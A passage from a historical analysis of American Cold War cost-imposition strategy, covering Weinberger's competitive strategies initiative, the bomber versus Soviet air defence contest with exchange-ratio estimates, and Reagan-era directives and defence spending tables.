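- making their existing equipment obsolete, which is what the programme's own briefing meant by imposing costs;
- making them doubt that their weapons and plans would work.

The United States could also decline to compete, as it did when the Soviet Union invested heavily in civil defence.

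Weinberger's annual reports for fiscal years 1987 and 1988 cited antisubmarine warfare and the ability of American bombers to penetrate Soviet airspace as past successes. The submarine case shows how the three steps were meant to work. The United States invested in submarine hunting, and the Soviet response included the surface fleet for home waters that Ekman describes. American planners could then ask what further move would keep the Soviets spending on that fleet.

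Two opposite Soviet reactions could count as success. *In Focus*, a 1987 report in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists antisubmarine warfare among the main points of leverage. It quotes the official hope that the Soviets would either shift resources to defence or forgo certain offensive forces because they could not overcome American defences. The outcome alone therefore can't show whether antisubmarine warfare had the effect its planners wanted.

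There is also no good account of what each side spent. Marshall said in 1988 that in all the earlier cases he knew of, officials had done little staff work or detailed analysis. They had perhaps roughly estimated the relative costs, without considering timing, and had thought the benefits "almost self-evident". Antisubmarine warfare may well have been a good investment, but the United States had strong reasons to hunt submarines whether or not this cost the Soviets anything.

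The Pentagon was also inconsistent about whether diversion helped. Marshall regarded Soviet spending on air defence as comparatively harmless, but the Office of the Secretary of Defense draft of 1986 presents the Soviet Union's vast force of interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles as a growing advantage for Moscow. It argues that offensive forces that looked equal were not equal in practice, because the United States had only limited defences at home. The Pentagon had every reason to stress Soviet strength in a budget request, but the argument is fair, because defences that are harmless in themselves can still reduce the value of the weapons they are built to stop.

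### What the task forces produced

Weinberger chaired a Competitive Strategies Council of the department's most senior civilians and officers, which first met on 21 May 1987. In July it set up a task force of fifteen people and gave them ninety days to study a large non-nuclear war centred on Europe. They started with more than 100 possible weaknesses in the Warsaw Pact's plans for an offensive, cut these to 38 points worth exploiting, and found that only 19 were of direct military interest to the department. From these they developed four proposals:

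- attack the main Soviet air bases, with unmanned aircraft leading;
- use long-range mobile weapons to hit Soviet forces before their artillery came within reach;
- disrupt the Pact's command system so that its commanders could not fall back on prepared options;
- prepare offensives in several theatres at once, because the Soviets wanted to avoid a long war on many fronts.

These were mainly plans for fighting a war. The Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* (1989), a sympathetic study by an American think tank, reports a task force member's view that success depended on fielding advanced weapons quickly and in large numbers, before Moscow could respond. That makes sense for winning battles, but a cost-imposing strategy depends on the rival making an expensive response.

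The proposals would also have cost the West a great deal. The Heritage Foundation gives early estimates of $15 billion to $60 billion over six years for the weapons used in the Pentagon's war games. Later estimates were $20 billion to $25 billion a year on top of planned budgets, and perhaps more. Even if NATO's members had shared the bill, it would have taken 5 to 10 percent of the alliance's annual defence spending. Supporters said cutting less useful weapons would cover part of the cost, but gave few details.

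Some Soviet countermeasures looked cheap. Smoke, decoys and electronic deception could mislead the sensors on guided munitions, and vehicles could hide under trees or beside buildings. In the mid-1980s the Soviets had already surprised NATO by covering tanks with reactive armour, which sets off a small explosion to deflect an incoming warhead. The Heritage Foundation judged that this made nearly all of NATO's advanced hand-held anti-tank weapons obsolete. It expected stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar, to be much more expensive to counter, and suggested that new air defences could cost Moscow tens of billions of roubles. The exchange ratio would therefore have varied widely between weapons.

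The Soviet Union could also respond through diplomacy, since a treaty that removes a threat can be much cheaper than building defences against it. Dennis Kloske, the head of the programme's steering group, recognized that Moscow might use arms control talks to delay or ban the new Western weapons, and he started a separate study of this. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had just prohibited ground-launched cruise missiles of certain ranges, including non-nuclear ones that the Heritage Foundation thought the new strategy needed.

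Reviews of the four proposals were mixed. The American commanders in the field found all of them feasible, but mostly ranked them according to their own interests. The Secretary of the Navy gave top priority to the plan for offensives in several theatres, while the Secretaries of the Army and the Air Force thought it infeasible. A committee of intelligence chiefs examined nine Soviet weaknesses that the plan assumed, and judged one valid, judged five conditional and rejected three.

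A war-gaming committee then spent six months testing the proposals and concluded that they would strengthen deterrence. Congress's auditors were less persuaded, and titled their review "Computer Simulations Did Not Clearly Validate Competitive Strategies". Andre points out that the committee knew its work had limits. It had not had time to run its simulations repeatedly, and nobody had asked it to work out whether the department could afford the proposals or what it would have to give up for them. The Pentagon's analysis office planned a second phase to test the effect of Soviet countermeasures, but dropped it when interest in the programme faded.

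The armed services were also concerned because the task force had favoured unmanned systems, munitions, sensors and mines, and had said little about the manned aircraft and other major systems they wanted most. Officers on the Joint Staff feared that unfinished analysis would affect the budget. Supporters of the initiative suspected that some officials kept asking for more studies to prevent any decision.

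George Bush endorsed competitive strategies in September and October 1988, during his presidential campaign. In a memorandum of 30 November, after Bush had won, Deputy Secretary William Taft barred planners from using secret weapons programmes in the initiative for the rest of the Reagan administration. Andre believes that the memorandum's policies together derailed the initiative. A second task force finished its work on non-nuclear strategic weapons that December, but reviewers found its report too general to act on. For most of 1990, the office that ran the initiative had only one officer.

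### Andre's verdict

Andre worked for a defence contractor, and the Pentagon commissioned his review for the programme's own office. He also thanked Marshall for help with it. He was clearly sympathetic to the initiative, which makes his main finding more convincing. He found that the council never proposed a decision directly about the long rivalry with Moscow, and that the Secretary never made one. The council's discussions could be useful, but they led only to more discussion.

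He found the analysis weakest in the areas that matter most to a cost-imposing strategy. The planners gave little attention to Soviet goals and strategies, to setting American goals for the competition, or to comparing alternative strategies. They usually thought through the first American move well, but found it much harder to work out a range of Soviet responses and how the United States would answer them. Most of the available computer models were suited only to that first move. Even after four decades of rivalry, the department had trouble finding enough people who could analyse a problem as a Soviet planner would. The intelligence agencies identified Soviet weaknesses well, but never produced the paper on possible Soviet futures that the planners repeatedly asked for.

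Still, Andre called the programme "at least a qualified success". It had brought senior civilians, officers and intelligence chiefs together to discuss long-term strategy, and it had produced new ideas for using unmanned aircraft and long-range weapons. The American command in Europe had written its own plan for applying the approach. Andre also gave weight to the scores of critical articles that appeared in *Pravda*, the military press and other Soviet outlets between late 1987 and the winter of 1988. Many of them drew on Georgiy Arbatov, head of Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and Canada. Andre suggested that, on the available evidence, the initiative may have had more impact in the Soviet Union than in the United States.

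The articles show that Soviet officials took the programme seriously, but not that Moscow spent anything because of it. Officials who wanted Washington to abandon a programme had good reason to denounce it whether or not it was hurting them. The timing is also evidence against a large effect on Soviet budgets, because the task force did not expect enough of its weapons to be in service until the mid-1990s, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

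The Heritage Foundation was more favourable, judging the approach sound and urging the new administration to revive the council, though with more work on costs and countermeasures. It cited as a success Marshall's argument that three decades of American bombers and cruise missiles had forced Moscow to invest heavily in air defence. But the decisions behind those weapons were made long before Weinberger's council existed, so Marshall could be right about their effect even if the initiative that took up his ideas accomplished very little.

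### Exhaustion or efficiency

Nothing in the 1972 summary suggests that Marshall expected to bankrupt the Soviet Union. He thought the competition would continue indefinitely, which is hard to square with a plan to end it by exhausting the other side. He wanted the Soviets to spend more in certain areas so that they would have less for more dangerous ones. In 1988 he said that officials in the earlier cases had likewise tried to increase Soviet spending on things that the United States preferred to the alternatives. In a later chapter, Andre also wrote that American strategy had to involve more than trying to outspend the Soviets, and that the department sought to contain the threat until political conditions improved, as it hoped they would.

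Marshall listed complicating Soviet efforts to stay competitive among the likely American goals, alongside making American forces more efficient. If an American move leads the Soviet Union to buy more air defence, most of the money must come from other Soviet forces in the short term, when budgets are nearly fixed. Over the fifteen or twenty years that Weinberger's planners considered, the Soviet government could instead raise its military budget, which would add to the total burden on its economy. A strategy meant to divert Soviet spending could therefore become one that exhausts the Soviet economy, even if American planners changed nothing.

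In August 1988, Frank Carlucci, who had succeeded Weinberger in late 1987, told officers at a Moscow staff academy that American doctrine was one of deterrence and did not threaten the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carlucci Rejects Soviet Claim on Military Policy*. He also told them that their country spent between 15 and 17 percent of its national product on the military, compared with 5.7 percent for the United States. Even if he wanted to increase that burden, he would have been unlikely to say so to a Soviet audience.

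Carlucci's reports to Congress are better evidence, because in them he was justifying the programme to the people who controlled his budget. He presented competitive strategies as a way to use scarce American resources better and so contribute to "the nation's fiscal health". Together with Marshall's own writing, the reports make efficiency and diversion the more likely aims. Some officials may also have hoped for a Soviet economic crisis, but the initiative had no plan for causing one, and its task forces never worked out how much the Soviet Union would have to spend.

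Andre concluded that this kind of long-range planning could not succeed without the Secretary's clear personal support. The Competitive Strategies Council did not outlast the Reagan administration, but Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment until 2015. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed in March 2025, and the Pentagon has since restored it.

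## American bombers and Soviet air defences

Advocates of cost imposition cite the contest between American bombers and Soviet air defences more often than any other case. For most of the Cold War the United States kept hundreds of bombers that could reach Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union built an enormous system to stop them. That system was plainly expensive, but it is much harder to show that the bombers caused the spending, or that the Soviets spent more than the Americans.

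### Why bombers are expensive to defend against

The Soviet border was about 12,000 miles long, and the United States and its allies had bases at many points around it. Bombers could approach from any of these directions, so defences on one stretch of the border did little to protect the rest. Defending against low-flying bombers required many more radar sites to cover the same area, because ground radar can detect them only at short range.

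Bombers also add to the cost of defending against missiles. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, explained why in *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), a Department of Defense memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson that McNamara revised in January 1966. A defender has to decide in advance how to protect each target, without knowing how the attacker will strike it. The attacker can wait until the day of the attack and then send only missiles to some targets and only bombers to others.

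Suppose a country defends 50 cities, spending 3 units per city on missile defences and 2 on bomber defences, for a total of 250. If the attacker sends only missiles to half the cities and only bombers to the other half, defences worth 125 go unused.

Bombers could impose costs on the Soviet Union only if it kept buying defences against them, and McNamara's reasoning suggested that it shouldn't. He told Johnson that even a very good American defence against one type of Soviet weapon would have limited value, because the other types could still devastate the country. He also thought that American missiles alone could inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet Union. A Soviet planner who reasoned the same way would have bought few defences against bombers. Balzer (2024), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, quotes McNamara calling the Soviet Union's defensive efforts "the greatest single military error in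 the world".

### From McNamara to the B-2

Ekman reports that McNamara cited cost imposition in January 1966 as partial justification for acquiring bombers, but the argument plays a small role in the memorandum. McNamara preferred missiles for retaliation, and calculated that bombers would be cheaper insurance than extra missiles only if the missiles proved less than about half as effective as expected. Bombers could still force the Soviets to split their defences, but he thought "a few hundred aircraft" would be enough for that.

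McNamara therefore used the argument while cutting the bomber force. The United States had about 600 operational B-52s and 80 smaller B-58s. He wanted to retire 345 of the older B-52s and all the B-58s, and to buy 210 FB-111s, a bomber version of a new fighter. This would leave 465 aircraft and cost $14 billion through fiscal year 1975, against $17 billion for keeping the existing fleet. He refused to start full development of the Advanced Manned Strategic Aircraft, a new bomber, 200 of which would have cost $8.9 billion. He also preferred to wait for clearer signs that Soviet low-altitude defences were improving before deciding whether to fit the remaining B-52s with a new short-range missile.

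By McNamara's reasoning, once there are enough bombers to make a rival defend everywhere, more bombers add little to the rival's costs. Later advocates used the cost argument more freely. The aircraft McNamara had refused developed into the B-1, and in December 1974 James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, recommended it to President Gerald Ford partly because of its effect on Soviet budgets. Schlesinger wrote, in a passage Balzer quotes, that such a bomber would "force large air defense expenditures" and so keep the money from "more worrisome Soviet programs". He expected the same effect from cruise missiles, which fly low and navigate by the shape of the ground. His recommendation is clear evidence, from before the Soviet reaction, that he intended to impose costs, and most claims of cost imposition lack such evidence.

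The Carter administration cancelled the B-1 and in 1980 revealed that it was working on a stealth bomber, later called the B-2. The Reagan administration revived the B-1 as the B-1B, which entered service in 1986, and continued with the B-2. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Weinberger justified having both bombers by telling Congress that stealth would force the Soviets to invest in new defences over many years while their existing ones became obsolete. He argued that they would have to pay for both systems at once, because the B-1B and a new cruise missile could exploit the gap left by scrapping the old defences.

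The Federation of American Scientists' *The Stealth Bomber* (1988) calls this "economic warfare" reasoning a "perennial last refuge of weapons advocates" and says there is "scant evidence" for it. The expected cost of the B-2 programme had roughly doubled since 1981, from $21.9 billion to $43 billion. The Federation also expected American cruise missiles to keep penetrating Soviet defences well into the twenty-first century. If that was right, the Soviets already had a reason to improve their defences, and the B-2 would have added less to Soviet spending than Weinberger suggested.

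By July 1989 the B-2, estimated to cost $500 million to $750 million per aircraft, was in trouble in Congress. The Air Force responded with a report that put Soviet investment in air defences at the equivalent of more than $350 billion over twenty years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-2 Is Key to U.S. Defense Strategy, Congress Told*. The Air Force had an obvious motive to choose a high figure, since it wanted to show how much Soviet spending the B-2 would make useless. Its claim that the B-2 could evade these defences concerned the aircraft's military value and did not establish that earlier bombers had caused the spending.

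### What each side paid

According to Ekman, the Soviet Union fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns, many radars and at least 15 major types of aircraft, some of them interceptors with no other use. He cites an estimate of $120 billion for the missiles alone, from Weinberger's report for fiscal year 1988. The full cost, including the aircraft, guns and radars, must have been much higher.

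The figure is also an American estimate in dollars. Analysts making such estimates usually priced Soviet equipment at what it would have cost to produce in the United States, so Schelling's exchange-rate problem applies.

In *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China*, Ekman (2015) calculated American spending himself because advocates seldom mention it. He added up the initial purchase cost of the main American bombers from the B-47 to the B-2, along with the tankers that refuelled them, and reached about $128 billion in 1987 dollars. He left out upgrades, crews, bases and operations. He argues that a proper account would include all of these, as well as weapons, maintenance depots and command networks, and would count only the forces likely to face each other. It might also include the lost value of older equipment that a new weapon makes obsolete. Including that loss would help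 the American case if the B-2 worked as promised, although the Soviets would already have spent the money on the older equipment.

The $128 billion is too high in one respect. It includes the B-2, which had not yet flown when Weinberger published his estimate and so cannot have caused much of the spending he counted. It also includes the tankers, which had other uses.

The omitted running costs matter more. McNamara's figure of $17 billion for keeping the existing fleet from fiscal year 1967 to 1975 included no new bombers. That is about $60 billion in 1987 dollars, adjusted for consumer prices as Ekman did with his own figures. At that rate, twenty years of running costs would add roughly $130 billion to the American total.

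| Soviet spending | American spending | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles only: $120 billion | Buying aircraft: $128 billion | 0.9 |
| All air defences, 20 years: $350 billion | Buying aircraft: $128 billion | 2.7 |
| All air defences, 20 years: $350 billion | Buying aircraft and running them for 20 years: about $260 billion | 1.3 |

The ratio of 2.7 is misleading because it compares an estimate for a whole defence system with the purchase price of the aircraft alone. The ratio of 1.3 is fairer but still rough, because the periods don't match, the price basis of the Air Force's figure is unclear, and the bomber fleet shrank over time. It also depends on counting all Soviet spending on air defence as a response to American bombers. If the bombers caused only half of that spending, the ratio falls to about 0.7. The evidence is therefore compatible with a ratio somewhat above or below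 one, and does not show that the bombers were a bargain.

Even at a ratio of one, the Soviet Union would have carried the heavier burden because its economy was smaller. Balzer reports that air defence took 15 percent of Soviet military spending in the 1960s. If that share still held in 1988, when Carlucci put Soviet military spending at 15 to 17 percent of national product, air defence cost the country a little over 2 percent of its output, which is a lot for one mission but far from total mobilization.

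### Would the Soviets have bought it anyway?

Ekman quotes Krepinevich and his co-authors, who argue that American investments in stealth and bombers in the 1970s forced the Soviet Union to spend substantially more on guarding its airspace. Much of the Soviet system was already in place by the mid-1960s, so those investments could not have prompted it, though American bombers of the 1950s may have. In 1965 the Department of Defense counted some 3,800 Soviet fighter-interceptors, 800 to 900 sites for the SA-2, the main anti-aircraft missile, and about 110 for the SA-3, which it believed the Soviets had designed for lower-flying targets. The Soviets had virtually finished deploying the SA-2 by 1964.

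The Soviet Union also had its own reasons to invest in air defences, which Marshall and Loftus had studied. Balzer adds that from 1945 to the early 1960s Soviet leaders, influenced by the German air raids on Moscow, spent more on air defences than on strategic offensive forces. Ekman accepts that the air defence service's interests and power might have led to the same investment whatever the United States did. He calls the case a "qualified success", pending better evidence.

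As missiles became the main threat, the United States reduced its own defences against bombers, which Weinberger acknowledged in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Turns to Air Defenses*. The Soviet Union kept spending despite the same change in technology, which suggests that its history and institutions mattered. But the United States could neglect its air defences more safely because it faced a smaller bomber threat. In 1965 it had 630 heavy bombers, while the Soviet Union had about 200, of which the Department of Defense thought only slightly more than 100 could reach American targets and return.

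After 1965 the United States held back on new bombers, but the Soviet Union kept investing heavily in air defence. Balzer treats this as evidence that Soviet anxieties drove the spending rather than American moves. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, by McNamara's argument, the Soviets would have needed defences everywhere even against a few hundred bombers, so a smaller American fleet might not have made their defences any cheaper. A clearer test would have required the United States to give up its bombers altogether.

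American choices probably had more influence on the kind of defences the Soviets bought. By 1965 the Soviets had modified some SA-2 sites to hit aircraft as low as about 1,500 feet, and they developed further low-altitude defences at great expense in the late 1960s and early 1970s. These measures make sense as responses to aircraft that could fly under the older defences. It is unknown how much of this spending was additional and how much displaced other air defence spending.

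In the mid-1980s, as the United States fielded the B-1B, new cruise missiles and the Pershing II ballistic missile, Soviet spending on territorial air defence rose by 8 percent, according to Balzer. This rise is more useful to a planner than the total, because it might represent the extra cost to the Soviets of responding to the new American weapons. By the Air Force's figures, the Soviets spent an average of $17.5 billion a year. A single rise of 8 percent would have cost them about $7 billion over five years, while growth of 8 percent every year would have cost about $23 billion. Even the higher figure is only slightly more than the $20.5 billion ceiling for the B-1B programme, which doesn't include the missiles.

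In 2012 Mahnken observed that nobody had written a detailed case study of this contest, particularly one using Russian sources. Balzer's later account draws on interviews that American researchers held with former Soviet officials in the early 1990s, but these don't prove that cost imposition worked. Vitalii Kataev attributed the Soviet missile buildup to "a kind of internal arms race" within the defence industry. Balzer uses this against McNamara's belief that each side was reacting to the other, but it casts equal doubt on the claim that American bombers drove Soviet air defence. General Danilevich, a military planner, said that Soviet air defences were not designed to detect the new American missiles and that Moscow was already compromising when the United States had deployed barely a third of them. The compromise was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Balzer says the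 Soviets signed out of desperation. On this account the missiles put real pressure on Moscow, but it responded by negotiating to remove part of the threat.

Andrew May, a senior official in the Office of Net Assessment, made a more modest claim for such strategies in *The Art of Tailoring Competitive Strategies*, an interview with Manea (2014). He thought planners should look for a rival's existing tendencies and try to amplify them, instead of trying to create new fears. The Soviet concern with air defence was one such tendency.

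### Did the money come from more dangerous forces?

Schlesinger hoped to divert Soviet resources, so the bombers could have been worth their cost even at a poor exchange ratio if they left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles. There is little sign of this in the totals. The Soviet Union had 224 launchers for intercontinental missiles in mid-1965 and 1,572 such missiles by 1975, while its submarine-launched missiles rose from at most 140 to 815. By 1975 it had passed the United States in both categories, despite what it was spending on air defence.

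The Soviet Union might have built even more missiles without the expense of air defence. The diversion argument looks stronger for the period before the early 1960s, because air defence then took more money than strategic offensive forces and the Soviet Union had few weapons that could reach the United States. But Balzer also reports that Moscow had to curtail its first intercontinental missile programme because the missile was so poorly suited to its purpose, and that larger forces had to wait for technical advances. Extra money therefore might not have bought many more usable missiles.

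Air defence more plausibly drew money away from other Soviet forces in the 1980s. In a January 1987 article on Weinberger's annual report, the Christian Science Monitor described Soviet defence spending as having levelled off over the previous decade. With total spending roughly flat, an increase for air defence had to come from elsewhere in the military budget. The Soviets still paid for a new class of mobile intercontinental missiles at the same time, so the cuts may have fallen on forces that worried Washington less.

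## The Reagan military buildup

The B-1B and the B-2 were part of a much larger American rearmament. Military spending rose by about half in real terms between 1980 and 1986, mostly under Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981. People who believe one country can exhaust another through an arms race usually have this buildup in mind.

American Heritage's *Reagan Outfoxes the Soviet Union* (2026) presents the buildup as part of deliberate economic warfare. On this account, Reagan and a few advisers began planning in early 1982 to attack the Soviet economy's weaknesses. They combined a high-technology arms buildup with covert aid to Moscow's opponents, pressure on Soviet oil and gas income, and limits on Soviet access to Western technology. Weinberger later recalled "a comprehensive strategy that included economic warfare".

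Weinberger's account calls for caution because he was looking back on what seemed a great success. But American Heritage also traces the plan to secret directives that Reagan signed in 1982 and 1983. The government has since declassified the two most important ones, and they differ from this account.

### What Reagan's directives ordered

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 32, a formal presidential order titled *U.S. National Security Strategy*, on 20 May 1982. One of its eleven global objectives was to foster "restraint in Soviet military spending" and loosen Moscow's alliances by making the Soviet Union "bear the brunt of its economic shortcomings".

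These aims conflict only if the economic pressure was supposed to come from a more expensive arms race. The drafters more likely meant that the West should stop cushioning the Soviet economy with cheap credit and technology, so that Moscow would have less to spend on weapons. A 1987 version of the strategy, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The New National Strategy*, supports this reading. The Soviet Union was to bear the brunt "in order to discourage excessive Soviet military expenditures", whereas a strategy of exhaustion would require those expenditures to rise.

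Directive 32 aimed to "increase the costs" of Soviet support for proxy and subversive forces, and a directive of the following year aimed to keep Soviet costs high in Afghanistan. Neither has a similar line about making the Soviets pay more for missiles, tanks or aircraft.

Reagan's advisers also doubted that economic trouble would restrain Soviet spending soon. In their April 1982 study for Directive 32, they judged that Soviet leaders were "probably prepared to accept sacrifices" to keep expanding their forces. The study is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *NSDDs (National Security Decision Directives)*, a folder from the files of the White House adviser Jack Matlock. It lists the Soviet willingness to sacrifice under threats to national security, though someone hoping to ruin the Soviet Union might have welcomed it.

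Reagan's priorities for improving American non-nuclear forces don't fit a cost-imposing strategy very well. Readiness came first, followed by command and communications, supplies and mobility, with modernization last. A planner who wanted to make Soviet equipment obsolete would have put new weapons near the top. For nuclear forces, however, Reagan did put modernization first.

The White House's *U.S. Policy Toward the Soviet Union* (1982) set the terms of a broader review that Reagan ordered in August 1982. Officials had to examine Soviet vulnerabilities, including the burden of military spending, and recommend ways of using them "to induce Soviet restraint". They also had to consider whether the Soviet system might collapse violently from within, and what that would mean for American security. The White House was therefore treating a Soviet collapse as something to prepare for.

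Richard Pipes, the chief Soviet adviser on the National Security Council staff, drafted the directive that followed, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its documents on the period. In the CIA's *NSC Meeting on US Policy Toward the Soviet Union* (1982), an officer who briefed the agency's director before the Council discussed the draft called it Pipes's legacy and described its essence as "broad-based policy".

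Reagan signed the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983) as Directive 75 on 17 January 1983. Under the directive, the United States was to resist Soviet expansion abroad, apply pressure for change inside the Soviet Union, and negotiate over disputes. Competition abroad, particularly over the military balance, was to "remain the primary focus". The United States would promote internal change "within the narrow limits available to us".

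One passage in the directive comes fairly close to a policy of exhaustion. The United States was to avoid "unduly easing the burden of Soviet resource allocation decisions", because relief would weaken the pressure for structural change. Refusing to lighten a burden is different from adding to it, though in practice the American buildup could have added to the burden while trade policy withheld relief. But the directive gives another reason for steady growth in American defence spending: it was the most important way to show Moscow resolve and staying power. It also warns that American resources were finite and already fell short of what the strategy required.

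The State Department's *Study Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Group on U.S.-Soviet Relations*, which officials wrote in preparation for Directive 75, may contain the best evidence that exhausting the Soviet Union was not the policy. One of its long-term objectives was "the decentralization and demilitarization of the Soviet economy", and driving the Soviet Union towards total mobilization would have done the opposite. The officials thought the United States "almost certainly lacks the capability" to bring about major improvements inside the Soviet Union soon. They also saw a real possibility that more pressure would make its rulers more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad, at least in the short run.

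Together, the directives suggest that the White House wanted Soviet leaders to face a harder choice between military power and economic reform, and hoped they would choose reform. This is close to the first of Mahnken's two routes to success, in which a rival finds an activity too expensive and cuts back. By that standard, the strategy would have failed if Soviet military spending had risen.

### Weinberger's Pentagon

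The evidence of deliberate cost imposition is much stronger at the Pentagon. In March 1982 Weinberger signed the Defense Guidance, a classified 125-page document directing military planning for fiscal years 1984 to 1988. Richard Halloran of the New York Times obtained the substance of it and published an account on 30 May. He later told the story in *Protracted Nuclear War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008).

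The leaked guidance became famous for its plans to fight a long nuclear war. None of its six nuclear objectives, which included limiting damage to the United States and always keeping some nuclear weapons in reserve, concerned Soviet budgets. But according to Halloran's newspaper account, the guidance also called for weapons that would be hard for the Soviets to counter and would impose disproportionate costs on them. Andre, in his review of the Pentagon's later planning programme, likewise found that Weinberger's early guidance stressed imposing costs. According to American Heritage, Weinberger described technological competition as a form of "economic warfare" in top-secret Pentagon documents.

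The guidance is good evidence of intent because Weinberger signed it before anyone could know how Moscow would react. Halloran believes Reagan approved it two months later through Directive 32. That is true of the nuclear strategy, since the directive explicitly calls for the ability to sustain a protracted nuclear conflict, but the directive doesn't repeat the Pentagon's language about weapons and disproportionate costs.

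Weinberger argued publicly that the United States had to catch up. DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service, quotes his warning to Congress in 1982 that if the Soviet buildup continued, "our ability to deter aggression will be inexorably weakened". In 1981 he had told senators that a stronger nuclear posture offered the best hope of a meaningful arms control agreement, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his testimony. He could have believed this and still wanted to strain the Soviet economy, but an agreement that limited Soviet forces would also have reduced their cost.

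People who think exhaustion was the real plan can reply that Reagan wouldn't have written it down. William Clark, his national security adviser in 1982 and 1983, recalled in a remark quoted by American Heritage that Reagan made his decisions with "two or three advisers in the room". If so, even the minutes of the National Security Council may not settle the matter. The Council's briefing on the Defense Guidance, catalogued in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* archive, lasted only 35 minutes. The reply has some force, but it makes the claim very hard to disprove, and the main evidence becomes the recollections of the people who would get the credit.

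Later papers offer little support for the idea that the buildup was part of a plan to exhaust Moscow. In May 1986 the strategist Fred Hoffman sent Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, a memorandum about competing with the Soviet Union after Reagan left office. In the National Security Council's *Hoffman Memorandum re Long Term Strategy Policy and Programs* (1986), he noted mounting evidence of Soviet economic and social problems and said they made a continued Soviet buildup less certain, but cautioned that similar predictions had failed before. If the White House had been running such a plan for four years, one would expect Hoffman to ask how well it was working. Instead, he treated Soviet economic trouble as something that might reduce what the United States had to spend, and the first problem he listed was "continuing fiscal stringency" in Washington.

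Reagan's successor, George Bush, rejected the idea. A 1989 policy paper from his administration, put online by RRCHNM, an American history centre, states that the purpose of American forces was "not to put pressure on" a weak Soviet economy. This is evidence of Bush's intentions, not Reagan's, though his administration evidently saw a need to state the point.

### What the buildup cost the United States

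American defence spending had started to recover before Reagan took office. According to a Carter-era Pentagon paper published by the State Department, real defence spending fell by 35 percent between 1969 and 1975, then grew by 10 percent from 1976 to 1980. Carter's last budget included plans for further increases in each of the following four years, according to the Defense Department.

The table uses federal budget records for national defence. The third column adjusts the second for consumer prices.

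| Fiscal year | Outlays, billions of dollars | Outlays, billions of 1987 dollars | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 134 | 185 | 4.9% |
| 1981 | 158 | 197 | 5.1% |
| 1982 | 185 | 218 | 5.7% |
| 1983 | 210 | 239 | 6.1% |
| 1984 | 227 | 249 | 5.9% |
| 1985 | 253 | 267 | 6.1% |
| 1986 | 273 | 283 | 6.2% |
| 1987 | 282 | 282 | 6.1% |
| 1988 | 290 | 279 | 5.8% |
| 1989 | 304 | 278 | 5.6% |

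Real military spending peaked in 1986 and then slipped, so the buildup ended well before Reagan left office. If spending had stayed at its 1980 level, the United States would have spent about $630 billion less between 1981 and 1989, in 1987 dollars.

That overstates the cost of Reagan's decisions, because Carter had planned to spend more too. The Heritage Foundation's *What Price Defense?*, written while Congress was trimming Reagan's requests, calculated that he would end up spending only $116 billion more than Carter had requested for fiscal years 1982 to 1986. This is about a tenth of what the United States actually spent in those years. Heritage wanted a bigger military budget, so it had a reason to make the increase look small. Still, Carter's requests are the right baseline here, because Moscow could expect American military spending to grow somewhat whoever won the 1980 election.

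The United States could bear the cost of the buildup. At its peak, defence spending as a share of national output was 1.3 percentage points higher than in 1980, an increase similar in size to Britain's during its naval race with Germany. But Britain's national debt shrank relative to its economy in those years, whereas American federal debt held by the public grew from about 26 percent of output in 1980 to about 40 percent in 1989. Both the buildup and Reagan's tax cuts contributed to this growth.

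Some American officers worried that the strategy would exhaust the United States. Halloran quotes General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 1982, as warning that trying to prepare fully for a protracted nuclear war could become "a bottomless pit". Such a war would have required many secure weapons and a command network with enough spare links to survive months of attack.

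### What the Soviet Union spent

When Reagan took office, American officials believed that Soviet military spending was rising steadily. A military briefing held by DTIC, the Pentagon's technical library, put it at 12 to 15 percent of Soviet national product and about $80 billion above American spending in 1981. In his Defense Department report for fiscal year 1983, Weinberger used a chart of the two countries' spending to argue that the United States had "yet to match their level of effort".

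The CIA then changed its estimate, telling Congress in 1983 that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976, compared with 4 to 5 percent in the decade before. Weapons purchases, the largest category, had been almost flat. The slowdown had therefore begun about five years before Reagan's first budget, and American officials had missed it while making the case for the buildup. Later CIA estimates showed growth picking up modestly after 1985, until Mikhail Gorbachev began cutting the military budget in 1989.

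No one outside the Soviet government could be very sure of these numbers. The Heritage Foundation's *The Reagan Defense Budget* cites William Lee, a former CIA analyst whose work had helped persuade the agency to double its estimate of Soviet spending in the 1970s. Lee thought the weapons budget had grown by 14 percent a year since 1970. The CIA's estimate of almost no growth covered a different period, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

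Pricing Soviet forces in dollars can also mislead anyone looking for a Soviet reaction. The calculations behind Weinberger's chart valued Soviet soldiers at American wages, according to Defense and the National Interest, a website on military policy. If Congress raised military pay by 10 percent, the estimated cost of paying an unchanged Soviet army could rise by 10 percent too. An American buildup that included pay rises could therefore appear to increase Soviet spending even if the Soviets had changed nothing. Holding prices fixed at one year's level removes this effect, but many of the comparisons politicians used didn't do so.

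Figures for the Soviet burden have a similar weakness. The 1981 briefing's estimate was 12 to 15 percent of national product, and Carlucci's in 1988 was 15 to 17 percent. Between the two, the CIA changed the prices it used, which raised the estimated share without any change in Soviet forces, so the estimates aren't comparable. If they were, the rise between their midpoints would mean that military spending outgrew the economy by more than 2 percentage points a year over the seven years, which would look like a substantial reaction.

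### Did Soviet spending speed up because of the buildup?

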